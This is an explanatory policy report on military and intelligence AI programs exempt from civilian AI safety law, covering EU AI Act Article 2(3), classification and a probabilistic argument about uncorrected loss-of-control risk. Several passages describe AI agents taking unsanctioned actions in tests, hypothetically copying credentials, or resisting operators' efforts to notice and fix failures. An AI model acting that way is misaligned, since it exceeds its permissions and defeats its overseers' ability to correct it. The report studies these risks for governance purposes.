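# Military and intelligence AI programs outside civilian AI safety regulation

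## Civilian AI safety rules and the state programs outside them

Civilian AI safety regulation is public law that requires AI developers or users outside the security services to assess, disclose, report or limit the dangers of their systems. Most of it is recent. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, California enacted the first US statute on the safety of the most capable models in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. All of these laws exempt military and intelligence work, wholly or in part. An exempt program is a military or intelligence program that develops or uses AI outside some or all of this law.

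Exempt programs increasingly run on the same technology that civilian laws target, and they take on its dangers too. ExecutiveGov reports that in May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks. An AI model is the trained network, and an AI system is the product or tool that someone builds around it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them to every system built on it, so no single application gives a full view of them. It therefore matters whether anyone inside an exempt program would notice that a system is dangerous and fix, restrict or stop it before the harm becomes irreversible.

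### What the civilian rules ask of a developer

The newest laws target frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Legislators needed a measurable criterion and chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, while the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25.

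The laws impose broadly similar duties on developers above the threshold. A developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies, reduces and manages catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, it must assess the model for those risks and publish a summary. It must also report serious incidents to a public authority. Some laws require an outside audit or protect employees who report concerns.

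- The EU AI Act requires developers to assess and disclose how they manage the risks of their models and to report serious incidents, duties that Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), treats as the common core of the European and American rules.
- California's SB 53 requires a published framework, a transparency report before deployment, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent) and protection for whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*.
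- New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports but lost its audit and whistleblower provisions in negotiation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.
- Illinois goes furthest on verification: from January 2028, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must pay an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, a duty for which Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), found no counterpart in California or New York.

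California's law sets a modest baseline. It passed only after legislators dropped the stricter parts of its vetoed predecessor, including a mandatory shutdown capability, a requirement to have safety protocols in place before training, and annual audits. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the largest developers it covers each earn more than $500 million a year. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI statute in December 2026, when Keith reported on the debate over whether it should (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

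Civilian AI rules are even weaker elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues mapped the provisions of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Only 22 percent of those provisions are legally binding, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Exempting military programs from civilian AI law therefore makes little difference in much of the world, and matters most in the few places where the civilian duties have some force.

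### How a program ends up out of reach

Some AI safety laws explicitly exclude state programs. The EU AI Act does not cover systems that suppliers place on the market exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, and Schwab and colleagues found comparable clauses across their sample. California's exemption depends on who is acting. A California Assembly analysis of the bill's late amendments lists an exemption for lawful activity of the federal government. Legislatures could later amend such clauses.

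A government cannot amend its AI law to cover programs that another government's authority shields. Under the constitutional rule of intergovernmental immunity, American states may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. Even if Illinois deleted every exemption in its statute, it could not audit the Department of Defense. Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law can also displace state law that conflicts with it or falls within a field it occupies. Preemption could release civilian developers from state rules as well, though for now this is mostly a prospect. Broadband Breakfast, in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), counted three main federal attempts to override state AI laws by late November 2026, none of them a statute: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency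 statement. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, although one of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

Even when a civilian AI law fully applies to a program, secrecy can prevent its enforcement because the enforcer cannot see the facts. Illinois developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, as the Illinois Senate GOP notes in *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). If an incident happened on a classified military network, the company could not lawfully include the classified details in its report unless the officials receiving it had authority to read them. California's statute partly addresses the problem by letting developers redact their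 published frameworks to protect national security, but this does not settle who checks the redacted material. Fixing the problem would require inspectors with security clearances, which a better-drafted scope clause or a favorable court ruling would not provide.

All of these barriers can apply to a single program at once, so an argument that overcomes only one may change nothing in practice.

### How classification works

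The United States classifies information by how much its disclosure could damage national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels: confidential for damage, secret for serious damage, and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but under the need-to-know rule, whoever holds the information must also judge that the person requires it for an official task.

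Special access programs add further secrecy by protecting particular information with stricter safeguards and access limits than its classification level would normally require. Even within the military, someone with a top-secret clearance may have no access to a colleague's program. The government does not acknowledge the existence of some of these programs. For the most sensitive, the Secretary of Defense can waive the usual reports to Congress and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee.

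*Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (IBTimes UK) describes three Department of Defense computer networks: NIPRNet, which carries unclassified work and connects to the internet; SIPRNet, for classified information; and JWICS, for top-secret material. SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. A company whose model runs on either one cannot monitor the model's behavior over the internet, as it would for a commercial customer.

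AI fits poorly into this scheme, which assumes that secrets are kept in documents that an official can hand over or withhold. *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*, in Punto Informatico, reports experts' fears that a model trained on classified data could disclose it, including the names of military personnel, to staff who lack permission to see it. A model can also produce a secret that nobody gave it. *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, in MeriTalk, describes a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom, in which a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans could work out which units will struggle over the next 60 days, even though no single document contained that assessment. If an AI's output can be more sensitive than its inputs, the records of what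 it did may also need protection, and a safety investigator would ask for those records first.

Officials also classify much material out of habit. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of an August 2026 Air Force notice, hundreds of officials have the authority to make initial classification decisions, they rely on outdated programs, and errors and overclassification are common. The backlog of paper records alone is about 140 million pages.

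### How agencies obtain AI

How civilian law applies to an agency's AI depends on where the AI came from. If an agency trained a model itself, there would be no civilian developer to publish a framework or file a report before release, and no company employees for a whistleblower clause to protect. Public reporting contains no clear case of an agency doing this with a frontier model, but it does describe many specialized projects. The Department of Defense has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and the ten that congressional auditors examined perform tasks such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions.

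Adapting a commercial model is a cheaper option. *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an article in The Decoder, summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review that cites an unnamed defense official. Under the plan, accredited data centers would combine a copy of a company's model with classified data such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Trials on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, would come first. Civilian rules would have covered the original model, but only people inside the program could test whether its safety behavior survived the additional training.

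An agency can also run a largely unmodified commercial model on a classified network. The agreements of May 2026 allow this, and *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) lists Google, Nvidia and SpaceX among the suppliers. Commercial models had already been used in classified settings before the training plan became public, for example to analyze targets in Iran, but they processed the classified data without being trained on it. In such cases, the developer's framework and assessments still describe the model the agency uses, but they don't cover the tools the agency connects, the permissions it grants or the failures that result.

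Civilian and military AI overlap in practice. The Pentagon offers its staff ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes both as versions tailored to military users. ChatGPT Mil is approved only for unclassified work, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Soldiers also build their own systems on such platforms. MeriTalk reports that one team, working in a tent at Fort Campbell in Kentucky, made an AI agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. A unit can thus create a new AI system in the field without anyone training a new model, and laws that regulate model makers largely do not address such systems.

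### Four dangers under one name

"Military AI risk" can mean at least four things. Misuse is harm that people intend, using a system that does as they ask. A targeting error is a wrong identification, as when a system marks an ambulance as a missile launcher and someone fires. Escalation happens when a crisis becomes a war, or a small war becomes a large one, because machines act or advise faster than leaders can think. Loss of control happens when an AI acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it, and the extreme case is called "takeover". Schwab and colleagues apply the term "loss of control" to systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, and to systems that get around human oversight or repeatedly improve themselves.

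Public discussion mixes different kinds of AI risk. KJZZ, for example, reports that researchers and international organizations are concerned about weapons that behave unpredictably, deaths among soldiers and civilians, and wars that escalate quickly. Civilian statutes also mix these categories. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes both misuse, such as a model giving expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

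A safeguard against one danger can be useless against another. An officer who must approve every strike may catch a targeting error but would not see an AI agent copying credentials on a server. Perfect obedience would solve the problem of control, but people could still misuse the system. Military organizations have long experience with wrong targets and unauthorized use of weapons, but much less with software that pursues a goal by means nobody ordered. Such behavior has already occurred during tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disclosed nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. These failures were well short of a takeover, and how they would lead to one remains contested. The World Internet Conference judges in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that the conditions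 that could trigger catastrophic outcomes are still poorly understood.

The main concern with exempt programs is loss of control over a general agentic system, an AI that can use tools to carry out long tasks by itself across many subjects. A program that only sorts drone footage can lead to the wrong people being killed, but that is a different problem from loss of control.

### How little is public

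The public record does not fully show which safety rules exempt programs follow. For civilian rules, Schwab and colleagues' researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, put the results to outside experts, and recorded a "confirmed absence" only where a completed search had found nothing. They left out defense and national security, where governments often regulate AI through unpublished instruments. A researcher cannot tell an unpublished instrument from one that does not exist, so any count of defense rules would have been incomplete by an unknown amount.

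The World Internet Conference also left military AI out of its assessment of 24 countries, citing research focus, though it called military AI an important part of the subject. Congressional auditors in the United States do have some access, but KJZZ called even their review of ten out of more than 300 projects a rare look inside.

The lack of a published military rule on loss of control does not show that the military has no such rule. When a ministry refers to internal safeguards without publishing them, outsiders cannot check its claim. Evidence about exempt programs therefore has to come largely from indirect sources, such as audits, leaks, procurement records, the published parts of military policy and the declassified history of older secret programs.

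## The argument that exempt programs leave risk uncorrected

With so little about exempt programs public, the concern about them rests on an argument, which concludes that a serious risk would remain even if governments regulated every civilian developer well. It has four premises:

1. Some military and intelligence programs are beyond the reach of civilian AI safety rules.
2. Some of these programs have, or will have, AI systems capable of a catastrophic loss of control.
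3. The programs' internal checks will not correct such systems reliably.
4. One uncorrected failure could be catastrophic even if every other developer corrects its systems.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. If a reader gives the first premise an 80 percent chance of being true, for example, and each later premise an 80 percent chance if those before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. Rejecting a premise changes what the danger is and who could reduce it, but does not show that exempt programs are safe.

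### What each premise requires

In December 2023, Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* criticized the Biden administration's "two-tiered approach", under which most federal agencies would have to assess and independently test their AI while national-security agencies were essentially exempt. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union made the same objection in a statement to the Senate. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the White House budget office, which was drafting the rules, to remove the exemptions. The Brennan Center later noted that the office had kept one for national security systems, which range from domestic intelligence programs to autonomous weapons.

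These critics were mainly worried about discrimination and surveillance, and the rules govern how agencies use AI, not how companies train frontier models. The argument about loss of control applies only if neither the program nor its suppliers are bound by duties that could catch that danger. If a supplier's legal obligations had already led it to find and remove the danger, the agency's exemption would matter little. A court might also read an exclusion narrowly and leave the program covered. Any remaining danger would then come from weak civilian law, which legislators could strengthen.

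The premise about capability requires a general agentic system able to evade its operators and do enormous damage. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled people at all cognitive work. A reply, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts as plausible that larger investments will produce AGI and that militaries will need it, but disputes that the state must therefore take over the research.

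Agencies currently seem to be behind the civilian frontier. According to Small Wars Journal, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), President Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in national security, tacitly admits this by ordering agencies to close the gap between publicly available models and the ones their staff can use. Buying models is the obvious way to close it. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense engaged OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in July 2025 to prototype AI agents, and has since certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for classified systems. The argument's premise would fail, leaving only the other dangers of military AI, if exempt programs kept to narrow tools or if people could stop any harm that even the most capable agents might cause.

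No safety regime catches everything, so the premise about internal checks holds only if exempt programs are worse than regulated developers at noticing and fixing dangerous behavior, or at least bad enough at it to leave a serious risk. Toh and Ayoub examined the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on national-security AI, which required agencies to test and assess "high impact" uses. An agency's own chief AI officer could waive those requirements if meeting them would unacceptably impede critical operations, and could renew the waiver every year without limit. Since no independent body verified compliance, Toh and Ayoub concluded that agencies were "effectively left to regulate themselves". NSPM-11 replaced that memorandum three months after they published, so their findings describe rules that no longer apply.

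Two other works explain why internal checks might fail whatever the current rules say. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China leads officials to accept AI systems that established safety engineering would reject. Independent experts cannot challenge these decisions because companies keep the workings of their models secret and the military classifies how it uses them. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that if a company trained AGI in secret with White House support, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether it was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would hesitate to consult outsiders because each one might leak. The essay is about companies,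 which civilian law could cover in principle, but a classified program would have the same shortage of critics.

The argument's premise would be false if exempt programs found and fixed failures as well as regulated developers do. Exemption would then only move oversight from one set of officials to another.

The last premise is that a failure could spread beyond the program and that defenders outside it could not contain the damage. The AI Futures Project distinguishes between failures in which the AI tries to keep people from noticing and fixing the problem and failures in which it does not. Operators can usually repair a system that does not resist. If a system resists, is more capable than its operators and has broad access, even a single failure may be impossible to correct. *Technology Roulette* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds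 that an AI system or pathogen that one country releases by accident could harm other countries just as much. The premise would fail if outside defenders could contain the damage. The result would still be a grave accident, but governments could treat it like other military accidents.

### Who accepts which premises

Writers who defend parts of this argument disagree about the rest. Khlaaf and Myers West support the claim that military checks are weakening, but they call "existential" AI risk speculative and think talk of it has helped cause the weakening, so they would reject the premise about catastrophic loss of control. They wrote in April 2025, more than a year before the UK AI Security Institute disclosed its test incidents. Those incidents make loss of control less speculative, but not necessarily catastrophic.

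Toh and Ayoub focus on civilian deaths, privacy and wasted money. A Lawfare article opposes secret, militarized AGI development because it would concentrate power and destroy public trust. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, does expect states that abandon safety oversight to deploy AGI they cannot control. But he criticizes the deregulation of the whole industry and would presumably expect the same failure from a civilian laboratory.

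CNAS comes closest to making the full argument. It predicted in a report that the American national-security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" a number of times. It judged that keeping humans in the loop would help little, and less over time, and that deterrence would not help either because it discourages attacks, not accidents. But the report covered synthetic biology and autonomous systems as well as AI, and most of the accidents CNAS had in mind were much less serious than an AI takeover. CNAS also said that nobody could reliably estimate the risks.

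These sources give fairly broad support to the claim that outside oversight of military AI is weak, but much less to the claim that the result could be catastrophic, because many of the writers were not arguing for that.

### How separate risks add up

A simple formula shows why one exempt program could matter so much. Let p_i be the probability that actor i suffers a catastrophic loss of control in a given year. If the actors' failures are independent, the probability that all of them avoid one is the product of the terms (1 − p_i). The probability of at least one failure is therefore:

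1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that six actors each have a risk of 1 percent a year. Their combined risk is 1 − 0.99^6, or 5.85 percent. If five of them are civilian developers and regulation cuts their risk to 0.2 percent each, while the sixth, an exempt program, stays at 1 percent, the combined risk falls to 1 − (0.998^5 × 0.99), or 1.99 percent.

Regulation has removed about two-thirds of the risk, but the exempt program's share of the total has risen from a sixth to about half. Even if regulation made the five civilian developers perfectly safe, a risk of 1 percent a year would remain, or almost 10 percent over a decade. Halving the exempt program's risk would now reduce the total by about half a percentage point, as much as halving the risk from all five civilian developers.

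Each premise corresponds to part of this calculation. If the program had only narrow tools, its probability of a catastrophic loss of control would be close to zero and it would have almost no effect on the total. If civilian law applied to the program, or its internal checks worked as well as civilian regulation, its risk would also be 0.2 percent and the total would be 1.19 percent. The formula also depends on the last premise, that any single failure is enough to cause the catastrophe. If defenders could contain most failures, the total would overstate the danger.

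### When the program uses a regulated developer's model

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because exempt programs buy from the same companies that civilian law regulates. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) expect defense contractors to build frontier models into existing military tools and expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as any other AI.

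In that case, part of the program's 1 percent risk comes from flaws in the purchased model, and the rest comes from what the program does with the model, such as training it further or giving it access to weapons and networks. Civilian regulation can reduce the risk from the purchased model's flaws even though it doesn't apply to the program. The table continues the illustration on the assumption that regulation cuts this part of the risk by a factor of five, the same as the developers' own risk.

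| Part of the program's risk that comes from the purchased model | Program's risk after civilian regulation | Total risk from all six actors | Program's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.99% | 50% |
| Half | 0.6% | 1.59% | 38% |
| All | 0.2% | 1.19% | 17% |

These totals still treat the remaining failures as independent. If the program's entire risk came from one developer's model, and a flaw in it always made the developer and the program fail together, the program would add nothing to the chance of a catastrophe. The total would be 1.00 percent, the same as for the five developers alone. But the failure would be worse, because it would affect civilian and classified networks at the same time.

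Sharing a model with a civilian developer reduces the program's risk only if the developer's corrections reach the classified copy and still work after the program's changes to it. The chance of at least one failure across the group cannot be lower than the risk of its most dangerous member, however closely the failures are linked. If the program's risk stays at 1 percent, the group's risk is therefore at least 1 percent. Sharing could also raise the civilian developers' risk if staff on a classified network discovered a flaw and secrecy rules kept them from telling the company that could fix it for everyone.

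### The case that agencies face different and sometimes stricter rules

Defenders of military oversight can reply that programs exempt from civilian AI law still have to follow other rules. Armed forces have managed dangerous technology for much longer than AI companies have existed, and they have their own reasons to want it under control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal for a national program, argues that an AI capability that behaves unpredictably or causes serious side effects is useless to the state. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, finds that militaries face strong institutional pressure to field robust and secure systems. Military specifications often make equipment tougher than its commercial equivalent, even when this makes it larger, heavier or harder to use.

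Military safety rules can also be more exact than civilian AI statutes, which mostly let developers write their own frameworks. The Department of Defense's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires programs to eliminate hazards where possible, minimize the rest and meet defined thresholds for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize current practice but consider such standards far better than the frameworks of AI companies, which promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number. The strictest level commonly used in established safety engineering allows a safety function to fail no more than once in 10,000 uses.

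The military also has powers that civilian regulators lack. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review a weapon before development and again before use, while California's law requires no official approval. Federal testing of civilian frontier models is voluntary under a June 2026 executive order, and developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A government could also build stronger checks into a new program. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a state project continually assess whether it can control systems smarter than people, keep the option of abandoning rapid development, and set rules for when staff must report information to their superiors.

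If all this worked, the exempt program could be the safest of the six actors. At a risk of 0.1 percent, it would contribute about a tenth of the 1.10 percent total, so legislators would do better to focus on the civilian developers.

The reply is strongest for weapons with a defined purpose. Safety engineers test whether a system does a particular job under known conditions. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design and have no test for vehicles in general. A general-purpose agentic system has no single job to be tested on. If the military applied its older standards strictly, it would have to reject many such systems or confine them to narrow tasks, and its exemption from civilian law would do little harm. The directive on autonomous weapons does not cover all of these systems, since an AI agent that manages a computer network is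 not a weapon.

Militaries also relax their standards when they want a capability badly enough. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft program, which ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition because of schedule pressure. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre thinks militaries might manage AI's risks more or less satisfactorily without competition, but fears that a perceived race would lead them to cut testing. *America's Superintelligence Project* similarly calls for balancing safety against "an imperative for speed".

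NSPM-11 now makes that tension official policy. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive US statement on AI in war and intelligence, so exempt programs do have rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the memorandum also tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Small Wars Journal observes that the memorandum treats speed and safety as parallel processes, although an agency could require a system to pass its safety checks before adopting it.

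## The national-security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a good test of whether some programs are beyond the reach of civilian rules, because its legislators spelled out the exclusion at length. Article 2 defines the law's scope, and its third paragraph sets out the exclusion for military, defence and national-security work.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) begins with a rule that limits the whole Act and, unlike the rest of the paragraph, does not refer specifically to AI systems. The Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law, and it must not affect the member states' competence over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with national security tasks. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

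Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" someone markets, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion therefore depends on the particular sale or use, so software can fall outside the Act when an army uses it but be covered when the police use the same software. The exclusion applies whether or not the army has modified the software.

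The exclusion depends on what an AI system is used for, regardless of who uses it. A private contractor that uses AI to sort intercepted messages for an intelligence service is exempt from the Act, as the service's own staff would be. But a defence ministry would have to follow the Act if it ran an AI system for a purely civilian purpose.

Finally, Article 2(3) exempts some systems that nobody has marketed or put into service in the EU. The Act normally binds foreign suppliers and users if people in the EU use their system's output, but not if that use is exclusively for military or national-security purposes. An American company could analyze satellite images in Virginia and send the results to the Polish army without coming under the Act. If the results went only to the American military, the Act would not apply even without Article 2(3), so deleting the provision would not affect a purely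 American program.

### How the exclusion grew

In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed excluding only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations among member-state governments, added national security to the exclusion. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that several digital-rights groups endorsed, describes this history.

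ECNL objected that nobody had defined "military purposes". It asked whether face scanning by a peacekeeping force would have a military purpose, and whether the answer would change if civilian staff on the same mission did the scanning. The final text added "defence", which makes the peacekeeping case easier to exclude, but Article 2(3) does not define military, defence or national security purposes.

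The groups wanted to limit the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. They opposed any blanket exemption for national security and wanted each use assessed for strict necessity and proportionality. They warned that governments could otherwise invoke national security to revive practices the Act bans, such as some live facial recognition in public places. The legislators did not adopt these limits, so neither the Act's prohibitions nor its paperwork requirements apply to excluded uses.

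### Systems that change purpose

The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* explains how the exclusion should work when a system has more than one use. Recitals guide the courts' interpretation of an EU law but are not binding rules themselves. This one justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. It also resolves several situations that Article 2(3) leaves unclear:

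| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must ensure compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells a system only for military use, and an army uses it | No | Nobody |
| Someone uses a military system for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily | Yes | Whoever puts it to the new use |
| A supplier sells one system for both military and civilian purposes | Yes, but the army's own use stays excluded | The supplier |
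| An army uses a system sold for civilian purposes | Not to the army's use | The supplier, for the civilian product only |

If a company sells drone software for tracking people on the ground to both an army and a border guard, it has to comply with the Act because one of its customers is civilian. It might try to avoid this by labelling the software "for military use only" while still showing it to border guards at trade fairs.

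The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject a similar maneuver, in which a supplier promotes a high-risk use in its marketing but disclaims it in the terms of service. The Act's main duties for AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk, and that classification depends heavily on the purpose the supplier intends. The guidelines do not address the military exclusion, but the same reasoning would count against the drone company's label.

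Even if the Act covers the drone software, the company may have few duties. Software that follows people at a border could be high-risk, while software that counts flooded houses probably would not be. The European Commission's FAQ cites an estimate from the time of the proposal that about 85 percent of AI systems would have no obligations under the Act.

If an army intelligence unit lends police detectives a program that searches social media for suspects, then under Recital 24 the police force, as the new user, becomes responsible for compliance. If the force has changed the program's intended purpose in a way that makes the program high-risk, the force can also take on the duties of a supplier, even though it did not write the software and may not be able to inspect it.

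Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that most such borrowed systems would be high-risk and ask what would guarantee compliance. In Besliu's *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argues that by the time a military system reaches civilian users, regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data or what they assumed in training it.

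The police could also claim that their investigation is a matter of national security, in which case the Act would still not apply to the program. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that national security covers preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilize a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population. Ordinary serious crime and general unrest fall under public security, which EU law does regulate.

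Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) points out that a supplier cannot apply this distinction in advance, because it depends on how serious and immediate a threat turns out to be. ECNL adds that developers will not build separate tools for a drug investigation and a bomb threat. The distinction is therefore hardest to apply where police and intelligence work overlap, and governments have an incentive to interpret the exclusion broadly there.

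### Whether the exclusion covers AI models

The Act's high-risk rules mostly cover particular uses, so its rules on general-purpose AI models matter more for a general agentic system that might evade its operators. The European Commission considers a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. If it does, its provider must assess and reduce that risk. Whether a military supplier has these duties depends on how Article 2(3) is interpreted, because its specific exclusions mention only "AI systems", not models.

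The argument that models remain covered is mainly textual. The military exclusion mentions only AI systems, while two nearby paragraphs excluding research and testing refer to "AI systems or AI models". In the text Slovenia circulated in 2021, the research exclusions also mentioned only systems. Legislators later added models to the research exclusions but not to the military one, where they could have made the same change if they had wanted to exclude military models too.

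The omission may still have been an oversight, and the opening rule of Article 2(3) could support the same exemption. That rule protects member states' competence over national security from the whole Act, including the rules on models. A government could argue that it cannot exercise that competence freely if its supplier has to describe a secret model to EU officials.

A developer that has placed a commercial model on the civilian market still owes the usual duties there if an army also buys the model. It is harder to say who is responsible for changes the army makes to it.

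The European Commission treats all later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. If an army paid the developer to train its model further on military data, the resulting version could therefore fall under the developer's existing duties. If the army or another contractor did the training, they would normally become the provider of a new model only if they used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. Further training on surveillance reports would ordinarily need far less, and the Commission says that few modifications currently qualify. An army can therefore have a model modified without involving the developer, and without anyone else taking on a provider's duties for the new version.

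A model trained only for an intelligence service is the most difficult case. The Act's rules on models apply to providers that place a model on the market, meaning they supply it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A service that trained its own model would not obviously be doing this. The European Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market, including use that affects the rights of people in the EU, as surveillance would. But spying is not a commercial activity, and the service could also rely on its government's competence over national security.

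A contractor that trained the model and sold it to the service would be in a weaker position, since a sale is plainly commercial. If the exclusion does not cover models, the contractor would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the training would exceed 10^25 operations, and keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office. On the wording alone, these duties seem to apply to the contractor. But a court would probably hesitate to enforce them against a member state's intelligence service, and could use the opening rule of Article 2(3) to avoid doing so.

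### Research and testing

Some military AI work would be outside the Act even without the military exclusion in Article 2(3). Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. An army that tested an AI agent on a live network could not rely on Article 2(8), but it could still rely on Article 2(3).

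These exclusions also benefit civilian laboratories. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines whether the Act applies to a developer that uses a powerful model only within its own organization. He calls the question open but favors reading the Act to cover such use unless its sole purpose is scientific research and development. The definition of "putting into service" supports this reading because it includes supplying a system for one's own use. Testing before internal use begins would arguably remain outside the Act.

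Pistillo notes that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development before it reaches the market. A civilian company that plans to sell a model therefore has reason to examine it for these risks while training it. A military laboratory that never intends to supply its model to anyone may never have this duty. If it used the model only to design better models, it could claim the research exclusion as well. The stage before release matters for loss of control because the incidents that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in July 2026 all happened during evaluations.

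### The Court of Justice and private firms

Some critics think the Court of Justice has already ruled out such a wide exclusion. On 6 October 2020 it decided two cases about government surveillance through telecommunications companies. *Privacy International* concerned British rules that required companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers' communications. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that required companies to retain such data. The governments argued that EU law did not apply to these rules because they protected national security.

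The Court disagreed. A national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is national security. EU privacy law applied because the governments had imposed duties on private companies. If a state agency had gathered the data itself, without imposing duties on companies, the result could have been different.

Verfassungsblog argues that Article 2(3) contradicts these judgments by excluding national-security work "regardless of the type of entity" that carries it out. It reads the judgments as limiting the national-security exception to government activity with no private involvement. The article treats this limit as a principle of the EU treaties, which override ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. If that is right, contractors would have to follow the Act even when they work only for intelligence services. Verfassungsblog adds that member states tried to insert an almost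 identical exclusion into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021, after losing in court.

Defenders of the exclusion have a good reply to the argument from *La Quadrature du Net*. In that 2020 case, the Court was interpreting a privacy directive that imposed duties on telecommunications companies, and it refused to let governments override those duties. A legislature may decline to regulate something it has the power to regulate, and the AI Act's legislators chose not to impose such duties on national-security work. They said expressly that this choice extends to private firms. Constantino and van der Linden, who dislike the exclusion, conclude from the case only that the treaties did not require it.

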